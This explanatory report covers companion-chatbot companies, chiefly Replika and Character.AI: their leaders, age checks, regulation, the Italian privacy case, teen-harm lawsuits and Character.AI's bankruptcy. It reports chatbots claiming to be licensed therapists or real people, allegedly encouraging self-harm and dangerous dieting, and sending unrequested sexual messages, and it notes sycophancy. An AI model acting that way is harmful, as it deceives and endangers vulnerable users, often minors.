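# Leaders of companion-chatbot companies and their safety record: Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and others

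## Who runs the companion-chatbot companies, and which laws bind them?

A companion chatbot is an AI character built for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship with its user. Some people keep one as a friend or partner, while others use one to act out scenes with a character from a film or comic. The two best-known companies are Replika, which dates from 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. Nomi, Kindroid, Janitor AI, Chai and Talkie compete with them. Bereaved families have sued companies in the industry, attorneys general (the chief legal officers of US states) have taken action against them, and since 2025 legislators have passed laws specifically for the industry. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal and regulatory trouble along with operating problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy,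 citing legal and operational woes*.

Companion chatbots and general assistants such as ChatGPT both run on language models, which write text piece by piece. General assistants are designed mainly for tasks, while a companion's makers give it a name, a history and a manner of speech that carry over from one conversation to the next. In a mid-2025 CNN report, *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears*, Duffy described characters that ranged from romantic partners to language tutors and wrote facial expressions and gestures into their replies. One called "Therapist" claimed to have a professional licence, above a disclaimer that it was not a real person.

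Companion chatbots and assistants differ in design, but people do not always use them as designed. Duffy noted that people were increasingly forming personal bonds with ChatGPT too. *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (TBPN Digest, 2025) summarises the Replika founder's argument that the assistant may even be the riskier product for someone prone to delusions, because users treat it as an oracle. Kuyda had a commercial interest in that argument, since she was selling a companion.

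### Where a company can control a companion

Companies have three main means of control: the training of the model, the content filter and age assurance.

Training shapes what the character tends to write but doesn't guarantee what any single reply will contain. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, then trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. If replies that keep people chatting get higher ratings, the model will tend to write more of them. Duffy reported that, after the first lawsuits, Character.AI changed its model for users under 18 to make them less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive content.

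Character.AI stopped developing its own large models from scratch and began adapting models that other developers had published. Its chief executive said so in a court declaration, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed. The change saved money, but it also meant that other firms had made the early decisions about what the model learned.

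A content filter is software, separate from the model, that blocks or rewrites messages judged to break the platform's rules. It can act on what the user types or what the model writes, and a company can adjust it without retraining the model. Filters can misjudge messages whose meaning depends on context. Karandeep Anand, who took over Character.AI in 2025, told users that the filter too often caught harmless material, and gave Duffy the example of blood in a vampire story. A looser filter will allow such stories, but it will also allow some harmful messages unless it can tell the two apart.

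Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birth date to behavioural estimates and identity documents. In mid-2025 Character.AI set its minimum age at 13 but did not verify the birth dates users entered. This also weakened its other protections, because a 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date got the adult model.

### Replika: from a memorial to a product

Kuyda worked as a journalist in Moscow before moving to San Francisco in 2015 for Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. She shared a flat there with her best friend, Roman Mazurenko, who was working on his own start-up. Mazurenko died suddenly. In the Masters of Scale podcast interview *Replika is building your next friend*, Kuyda recalls that he left little besides some clothes, a few neglected social media accounts and years of text messages. She was already developing conversational software, so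 she used the messages to build a chatbot that answered in his style. She says that talking to it helped her grieve.

People who had never met Mazurenko then began confiding in the chatbot. Their openness surprised Kuyda and gave her the idea for Replika, an AI friend available at any hour. At first, she measured success by whether a single user said it had changed their life. More than 30 million people have signed up since 2017. Kuyda says most users talk to their Replika a couple of times a day, with one long session before they go to sleep. The company limits the app to adults and earns its money from subscriptions.

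Kuyda no longer runs Replika. The company's *Press & Research* page lists Dmytro Klochko as chief executive and describes him as a user of the product, but gives no date for the change. TBPN Digest still called Kuyda the chief executive on 7 August 2025, so if that title was current, Klochko took over after that date.

Kuyda, whose Replika was the first well-known companion app, has a newer company called Wabi. In 2025, when Wabi was a platform for making and sharing small apps, it raised $20 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had also led a large investment in Character.AI. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reported that Kuyda opened Wabi's shared assistant to the public on 19 October 2026. Groups of friends can use it to plan a trip or keep a calendar.

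### Character.AI: two founders and a licence

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000, and his early work there included spelling correction for its search engine. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) credits him with a key role in several later technologies, including LaMDA, Google's conversational language model. In 2017, he and seven others published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Daniel De Freitas started the Google chatbot project that grew into LaMDA.

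Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas wanted to release the chatbot they had built at Google to the public. Google's executives held it back because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, in part as a way around Google's caution. Shazeer later told an interviewer that large companies saw too much risk to their brands in launching anything fun, a remark that lawyers for bereaved families have since emphasized.

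Investors valued the start-up at $1 billion in 2023. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the chief executive's declaration, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

In August 2024, Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, returned to Google with some of the company's research team. The deal also gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology as it then stood, according to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*. Potter Anderson (2024), the law firm that acted for Google in Delaware, described the same terms but gave no price. Press reports put the price at $2.7 billion.

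Google paid to use Character.AI's technology and hired the people who had made it, but it did not buy the company. The distinction matters because a buyer would have taken over Character.AI's shares, and with them its product, contracts and debts. Character.AI kept its app and users and could still license the same technology to others. Press reports at the time said much of the money was going to buy out its investors. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

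Google and the founders still faced legal claims after the licence. Families named Google in their lawsuits, and Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had moved to settle them by January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas personally alongside Character.AI.

Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel, became interim chief executive on the day of the announcement. Days later, at a staff retreat in Napa, California, he faced about 100 employees who knew him only as the company's lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that he was prepared for them to yell at him. Perella held the post until June 2025, and the first families sued during that time.

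Anand came next, after 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, where he had led business products. He was already advising Character.AI's board. He told Duffy that the company was "doubling down on entertainment, doubling down on trust and safety". Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff and systems that write and enforce a platform's rules. On 18 September 2026 the company announced in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) that Anand was leaving for Disney and that it expected members of the technical team to join him. Disney made him its first chief technology officer, starting on 2 October, a year after it had sent Character.AI a legal demand to stop using Disney characters, as *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted. According to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), 66 of the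 86 employees went to Disney and 18 stayed to keep the app running.

Colin Adams was Character.AI's chief executive by mid-October, when the company was already in bankruptcy. Its 2 December post, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names a little-known firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the platform at just over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. This is the second time in just over two years that a much larger company has hired Character.AI's leader and many of its engineers and taken a licence, but not taken over the app and its users. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

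Shazeer has also moved again. He was co-leading Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, when he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) says De Freitas was in the group Google rehired in 2024 for its research unit, DeepMind, and mentions no later move by him.

### The rules

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was the first federal body to question the industry as a group. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its power to demand written answers for a study without accusing anyone of an offence. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children,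 and enforce their age limits.

The orders required the recipients to answer, but not to change their products. Character.AI was the only specialist companion company to receive one. Replika, Nomi, Kindroid, Janitor AI, Chai and Talkie did not, although several allow sexual content that the larger companies restrict.

Two state laws apply more broadly, covering any company that offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243 in October 2025. New York's law passed as part of the state's 2025 budget and took effect before California's. As enacted, the two laws compare as follows.

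| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Telling users that the chatbot is not human | Required where a reasonable person might be misled | Required for all users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent such content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
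| Extra duties towards minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | None |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

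California's SB 243 imposes extra duties only for users the company knows are minors, and it doesn't require the company to find out who is one. A platform that accepts any typed birth date will know of fewer minors than one that checks, so it will owe the extra duties to fewer of them. New York's law avoids this problem by treating all users alike, but it gives children no more protection than adults.

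The laws also define companion chatbots differently. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for bots such as those used for customer service. A general assistant could count as a companion under California's definition if people can use it as one.

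Attorneys general can also act without a law specific to companion chatbots. Kentucky's case against Character.AI and its founders rests largely on general consumer protection law, which applies to chatbots as to any other product.

Chinese rules that took effect in mid-July 2026 aim to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots, especially those with human-like personas. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the rules ban minors from relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact when the user seems to be in a mental crisis. The government is reportedly motivated in part by a falling birth rate. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that officials feared chatbots could take people "out of the marriage market" and also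 worried about addiction and psychological harm.

An American company can meet most of its duties under the two state laws with notices, a crisis protocol and some filtering, without changing the relationship between user and chatbot. A limit on dependence is harder to meet. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that people come to Replika for a deep connection and the feeling that someone is there for them at any time, whatever form the relationship takes. A regulator would have to decide when that becomes dependence, and a company would have to design a companion that doesn't take users past that point.

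## How did Replika's leaders respond to users and regulators?

Eugenia Kuyda's case for AI companions starts from loneliness, including her own. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in February 2023, she described a solitary childhood in 1990s Moscow and the friends in her twenties who accepted her as she was. She wanted Replika to accept other people in the same way. Her thinking is close to that of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who held that people grow when someone accepts them unconditionally. She also shares his optimism, and told Masters of Scale in late 2024 that everyone, deep down, is "wired toward positive growth".

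Kuyda does not deny that a companion that makes people feel accepted can also make them dependent. She told Masters of Scale that a companion designed to hold attention would turn out badly, and compared it to a relationship that someone thinks about all day. She would instead train the AI to improve the user's life. In 2023 she called that goal happiness, but by late 2024 she preferred "flourishing", a term from Harvard research that covers purpose, health, friendships and financial stability. She pointed out that a bereaved person can be unhappy and still be flourishing. She also wants users to pay for the product so that the company has no reason to sell their attention to advertisers. But subscriptions still give the company an incentive to foster dependence, because users who can't do without a companion keep paying.

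Kuyda said in 2023 that Replika already measured how people felt after a conversation. That is a much narrower measure than flourishing, since a user could enjoy every conversation while drifting away from friends. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 in Replika's Reddit community. It found evidence of harm through emotional dependence that resembled dependence between people. Because users chose to write these posts, the study can't show how common the harm is.

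Language models also tend to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that a companion should sometimes challenge its user, for example by asking why they have been scrolling through Twitter for five hours. This differs from the companion she described in 2023, "super supportive, always there on your side". She also suggested that a companion might advise a user to drop a friend who was a bad influence. That advice could be sound, but it could also leave a lonely user with only the chatbot to talk to.

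Kuyda had not expected users to seek romance with Replika. In 2023 she estimated that perhaps 40% of them wanted a romantic partner, and she had no objection if romance brought the same benefits as friendship. But in an October 2025 interview with Rödder, published in February 2026 as *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, she said that, as far as the company knew, only a small number of people used Replika for romance. According to Rödder, Kuyda had stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 and stayed on as an adviser.

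### The removal of erotic roleplay

Erotic roleplay is sexual conversation in which the chatbot plays a partner. Kuyda says that Replika never set out to offer it, and that users found the language model would take part if they led the conversation there. Around 2018 the company first moved to stop them, but it relented after hearing from users who were disabled, bereaved or unhappy in their relationships. At that time a language model wrote only about 10% of Replika's side of the conversation, and the rest came from scripts and stored replies. By early 2023 the model wrote about 90%, and the company had much less control over what users saw.

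Some users complained that Replika sent them sexual messages they had not asked for, according to Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Kuyda for the podcast Pioneers of AI. Reviewers in both main app stores also objected to inappropriate sexual content. In February 2023 Luka, Replika's developer, disabled erotic roleplay.

Kuyda returned to The Cognitive Revolution that month, a week after her first interview, to explain the decision. She said Luka could not guarantee a safe experience with unfiltered models, and that users who wanted sexual content would push the product in that direction and alienate everyone else. From then on, she said, Replika would stay within "the PG-13 zone", after the American film rating that warns parents of children under 13. She said the decision had cost the company a little revenue and that an openly adult product would have earned tens of millions of dollars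 a month.

She described the upset users as a small minority. She had expected an outcry, because users had flooded the app stores with one-star reviews after Replika once stopped letting them choose a profile picture. This time, according to *AI Gossip* (2025), there was anger, grief and confusion across Replika's online communities, where one user wrote that "It's hurting like hell". People felt they had lost a friend or partner, and that both the chatbot and the company had betrayed them.

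Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher (not the Character.AI co-founder Daniel De Freitas), studied the episode with colleagues in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They compared what users wrote before and after the removal, then ran experiments. They attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", meaning that users felt the companion they knew had been replaced by a different one. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In the follow-up experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. If this explanation is right, any update that changes how a companion behaves can cause grief, even if the change has nothing to do with sex.

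Luka partly reversed the change. By 31 March 2023 it was allowing sexual conversations for people who had been active users on 1 February, but not for anyone who joined later. *AI Gossip* adds that the restored features were for paying users.

By late 2024 Kuyda had changed her account, telling Masters of Scale that some safety updates had been "a little bit too robust" and that the company had made its changes too abruptly. She had phoned hundreds of users to hear about their distress. She said that if her husband woke up five times smarter, she would want her regular husband back. By then Replika let people return to the model they had when they signed up. That protects users' attachment, but it may also keep an older model in use after the company has made a safer one.

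### The Italian case

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after press reports about Replika. Its president issued an urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), requiring Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they write, so the order amounted to a ban.

The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It requires a company to have a recognised legal basis for each use of personal data, such as a contract or the user's consent, and to explain those uses clearly. The Garante found that Replika's privacy policy did neither. Luka could not use a contract as its legal basis for children's data, because Italian law does not let minors make contracts of this kind.

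The Garante also found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. Luka's terms at the time banned children under 13 but allowed older teenagers with a parent's permission, although both app stores rated the app for people over 17. Luka later told the authority that the minimum age was 18. Kuyda had said on The Cognitive Revolution that the app "was always age-gated", and Luka said its mobile app had an age gate before the order. The Garante concluded that there had been no age checks.

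Luka blocked Replika in Italy and then negotiated with the Garante. In June 2023 it offered Italian users a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content, and argued that payment cards would provide a further age check. On 22 June the Garante suspended the ban on six conditions, including an age gate, a waiting period to stop rejected minors from entering another birth date, and a plan to let users report inappropriate content. Luka said in July that it had met all six.

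The case continued after the suspension, and in February 2024 the Garante formally charged Luka with GDPR breaches that existed on the day of the original order. Its final ruling, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), upheld most of the charges and also examined how Replika worked by then.

| | On 2 February 2023 | In April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General grounds only, with none given for training the language model | A ground for each use of data |
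| Transparency | Policy in English only, with no storage periods and no clear statement that the service was for adults | Adults-only rule stated, but still in English only and without storage periods |
| Age assurance | None, at sign-up or during use | An age gate that users could get round |

In technical checks in 2025, the Garante found several ways past the age gate. A child could register with a false birth date, correct it afterwards and keep the account. Someone Replika had turned away could try again in a private browser window with a different email address. Luka had also promised to detect minors from the way they wrote, but the system asked users to confirm their age only when they stated outright that they were under 18.

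Luka defended itself in its 2023 letters. It said its legal basis under the GDPR was its contract with users for running the chat and "legitimate interest" for developing its model. It also argued that its European base was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead regulator. The Garante rejected the argument about the Netherlands because Luka had not given even the name or address of a Dutch company. Luka neither filed a defence against the formal charges of 2024 nor asked for a hearing. The Garante dropped one charge, about children's consent, on its own initiative because it accepted that Luka did not offer the service to minors.

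The Garante's *AI* press release of 19 May 2025 announced a €5 million fine. The authority also gave Luka 30 days to correct its privacy policy and age checks. Replika did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). In October 2025, Kuyda told Rödder that the matter "has been resolved" and had mainly concerned simple things, such as whether Replika had an age gate. But an appeal against the decision was pending at the time, and the Garante's website still listed it as pending in May 2026.

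The Garante had opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trains its model. It asked what data the company uses, how it assessed the risks and whether it makes the data anonymous. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that Replika does not train on conversations in the app. But in May 2023, Luka had told the Garante that it improved its model with users' reactions and short extracts from their conversations, after removing names and other identifying details. Luka may have changed this practice by the time Kuyda spoke, or she may not count such extracts as conversations.

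### Did the Italian order cause the removal?

Kuyda denied outside pressure at the time. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had just mentioned Apple and OpenAI, suggested that nobody was forcing her to make the decision, she agreed: "No one pressured us at all". She said the decision wasn't necessarily connected to anything beyond the growing scrutiny of AI.

Luka presented the matter differently to the Garante. On 31 March 2023, when it asked the authority to lift the ban, it listed the limit on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken in response to the order. This shows that Luka used the limit to argue for returning to Italy, but not that the order prompted the original removal. The order covered only users in Italy, and Luka had already complied by blocking them, so it had no legal need to change the product for anyone else.

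The timing still suggests that the order had some influence, since Luka removed erotic roleplay in the same month that the Garante objected to sexual replies reaching children. *AI Gossip* attributes the removal to concerns about children's exposure, which fits both the order and Kuyda's wish to act before something went wrong. The order may well have hastened a decision Kuyda was already inclined to make, but neither she nor Luka has said so.

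### The complaint to the FTC

On 28 January 2025, the American campaign groups Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka for deceptive and unfair practices in Replika's marketing and design. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises the allegations, including that Luka aimed its advertising promises at vulnerable people. Adam Billen of Encode said that Replika promised a girlfriend and therapist who would cure loneliness and treat mental illness, but delivered a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

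Kuyda had already addressed part of this charge. In 2023 she said Replika had moved away from advertising about mental wellness to avoid attracting more emotionally vulnerable people, and in late 2024 she said it was not a mental health app. Yet the Garante had found in February 2023 that Replika still offered, on its website and app-store pages, to calm anxiety and teach users to cope with stress. Months after the complaint, Kuyda told Rödder that people could think of Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one".

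The FTC does not appear to have acted on the complaint, and Luka was not among the seven companies it questioned about companion chatbots that September. The commission has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. This may partly explain the apparent inaction, although the complaint also concerned what Luka told its customers.

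### Industry standards or laws

Kuyda would rather the industry set its own rules. Asked in early October 2025 about the bill that became California's SB 243, she told Rödder "I don't like it" and said that companies would develop better standards with researchers. In her view, regulation can only ban things. She had told Masters of Scale that the technology changes too fast for officials to follow and that most founders mean well. She wanted companies to state what goal their companion is designed for and how it makes money, so that users could choose.

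Kuyda does accept some limits. She told Rödder that filters for suicide, self-harm and hate speech "have to exist", and told Masters of Scale that children should not use companions until the effects are better understood. When Rödder asked how she could rule out a death like those that had led families to sue Character.AI and OpenAI, she said she could not guarantee that, but that nothing similar had happened at Replika. The Garante's 2025 decision refers to documented cases of self-harm associated with the chatbot, but gives no details.

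Rödder also objected that Replika asks users their age but doesn't require proof. Kuyda replied that most users are over 30, that people don't want to show identity documents, and that the company would have to store very sensitive data if they did. Rödder pointed out that Kuyda had just described a version of Replika that could read a user's email, calendar and purchases.

Campaigners doubt that companies will restrain themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project welcomed the FTC's inquiry in 2025 and accused companies of rushing products to market without adequate safety testing. Replika's history in Italy supports the campaigners on one point, because the Garante found that Luka introduced age checks only after the order of February 2023. The Garante began with a ban, as Kuyda would have predicted, but then used the prospect of lifting it to obtain changes to the product. Those changes were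 incomplete, and two years later the Garante's staff could still get past the age gate.

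## How did Character.AI's leaders respond to harm to teenagers?

While Noam Shazeer ran Character.AI, he talked about users' attachment to its characters mainly as a business opportunity. In spring 2023 he joked to a reporter that the company would "replace your mom". He immediately took the joke back, according to Fortune (2023), which also noted that the app's users skewed young. That September, an interviewer for the investor Andreessen Horowitz mentioned that daily users spent an average of two hours on the app. Shazeer replied that all entertainment amounts to "imaginary friends that don't know you exist". He called the world's billions of lonely people "a very, very cool problem".

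The product appealed to people because it offered long conversations with a character who seemed to know them. A year later, a bereaved mother argued in court that these qualities made it dangerous.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises what his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged happened next. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide on 28 February 2024,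 shortly after a last exchange with the character.

Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google that October. She argued that the app was a defective product because it did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and let characters insist they were real people. The characters also imitated human habits, such as nervous stuttering. Her other claims included negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

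All the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on their request to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

| Issue | The defence | Judge Conway's decision |
|---|---|---|
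| Speech | Chatbot output is speech, and users have a right to receive it | The company may invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage" |
| Product liability | The app is a service | The app is a product for claims about defects in it, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it |
| Google | It invested and supplied services but did not make the app | Garcia may pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting |
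| Shazeer and De Freitas | The Florida court has no jurisdiction over them | Request denied for now; they may try again in 90 days, after Garcia has gathered evidence on the point |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous, and was not directed at Garcia | Claim dismissed |

Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than many reports suggested, because she did not decide that the First Amendment leaves chatbots' output unprotected. She found that the defendants had compared Character.AI with video games and social media, which are protected, without explaining why the similarity mattered. In her view, speech has to express something. She cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. The company could have raised its First Amendment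 defence again with fuller arguments and evidence.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only reasonable question for a court is whose speech they are. He also rejects her distinction between the app and its content, on the grounds that an app's design is itself a form of expression and nobody can discuss its defects without discussing what it does. That objection is stronger for some of Garcia's complaints than for others. A court can consider a missing age check without reading any messages, but it can hardly separate a character's claim to be human from the character's words.

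Conway said that similarity between Character.AI's model and LaMDA, the founders' earlier work, would not have been enough on its own to support the claims against Google. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs, and that Google's researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway accepted that such warnings could show Google knew the product was defective. Goldman points out that Google might later have rebutted this inference with evidence of what either company had done about the warnings.

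Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. The trade groups NetChoice (2025) and Chamber of Progress supported the request, citing a 2023 Supreme Court decision on whether Twitter had aided terrorists who used its platform.

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, both founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). The case formally ended in October 2026 without a trial. Conway's order therefore remains an early ruling by one trial judge that no higher court has reviewed, and no jury has decided whether the company was responsible for Sewell's death.

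### The other families and the states

The defendants settled four more cases at the same time, brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York who alleged that the chatbots had harmed their children. One mother who had sued anonymously went public in September 2025, when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). She said her autistic teenage son had downloaded the app in 2023 and become the target of "online grooming and psychological abuse".

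The states' actions against Character.AI continued after it settled with families. Texas's attorney general has investigated the company over alleged inappropriate interactions with minors. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued in January 2026 in a filing with many details blacked out, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October.

Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes several conversations that Kentucky dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended dangerous dieting. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The state also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to end their life.

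If the email is genuine, at least one user told the company directly, months after Garcia sued, that its chatbots could still do this. The other conversations are harder to assess. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how they came about, and the state says at least some of the users were children but does not give every user's age.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but has said that it prioritises users' safety. A Google spokesperson said Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Google had made a similar argument in Garcia's case, which settled before anyone could test the argument against evidence.

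### From a separate teen model to a ban

Shazeer and De Freitas, who had launched the product, had returned to Google by the time Garcia sued, so other people had to answer for it. The app had been rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Jerry Ruoti, the head of trust and safety, said in October 2024 that Character.AI's rules already prohibited promoting self-harm and suicide, and that the company would add more protections for minors.

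That December the company introduced its separate model for under-18s. In March 2025 it added weekly reports for parents, showing how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The reports did not include the conversations, and parents received a report only if the teenager had entered the parent's email address.

Neither measure did much to protect children who had entered an adult's birth date. Teenagers who gave their real age could still talk to a companion for hours, because the company had changed what the characters were likely to write but not the kind of relationship users could have with them.

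On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The company also promised to check users' ages more rigorously, by combining its own estimates with outside verification.

The company and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, explained the ban differently. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling its measures "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its peers'. The company's announcement also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Anand presented the ban more as a product decision, saying there were better ways than chatbots to entertain teenagers. That suited his plan to turn Character.AI into an entertainment company, but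 it doesn't explain why the company had spent the previous year trying to make chat safer for teenagers instead of ending their access.

Outside pressure explains the timing better. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the FTC ordered the company to answer questions about children, Garcia and the anonymous mother testified to the Senate, and California passed SB 243. None of these required a ban, but the families were suing over open-ended chat, and every month it stayed open to minors could bring new claims.

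Critics gave the company little credit. Kentucky sued after the ban took effect, accusing the defendants of subjecting children to an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" without effective safety measures. In 2026 the company announced further changes, which Giella summarises as more help for users who express suicidal thoughts, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

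Little public evidence shows whether the ban worked. Attorneys general said in November 2026 that more than 2.1 million of the company's US accounts belonged to registered minors, about a tenth of the total. Teenagers could keep their accounts for other features, so that figure doesn't show that the ban failed. Kentucky's examples are also inconclusive, because the help-centre email predates the ban and Horwitz dates the others only to 2025. Judging the ban would require knowing how many minors the age checks wrongly treated as adults and where the teenagers who lost access went.

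### Costs, lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. Chapter 11 let the company keep operating under court supervision while it looked for a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned users that the platform would close if no suitable bid came in.

Character.AI's costs alone were enough to make it fail. Bot Mutiny reports further figures from the court declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive. Between January and August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month, far above its record monthly revenue of $5.3 million. Subscriptions never earned more than $2.8 million a month, and the advertising and in-app purchases it added in 2025 and 2026 did not make up the difference. In August it was losing $8 million to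 $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

Adams said that legal costs had contributed, but the reported figures don't separate them out. Character.AI would have lost money even without the lawsuits, as many AI companies do. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, who reported on the declaration, argued that its larger competitors survive similar costs because they can keep raising money or draw on advertising revenue. The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI most by making investors unwilling to cover its losses, though the company has not said so. Adams did say that many employees had left because they doubted the company would last.

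Disney's agreement with Character.AI on transition services is dated 18 September 2026, the day Character.AI announced that Anand was leaving for Disney. The agreement included terms on exclusivity and prepayment, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney signed its $20 million licence offer on 13 October, the day after the bankruptcy filing.

### Who gets the children's data?

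Disney's offer excluded the app, which needed a different buyer. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. The company tried to keep the backer's identity secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The winning offer is worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

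By then 42 attorneys general, including Kentucky's but not Texas's, had asked the court to reject the planned sale of users' data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case as California's attorney general presented it on 24 November. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, linked each chat to a user's profile, and included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some chats were sexually explicit conversations with children, and in others users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors.

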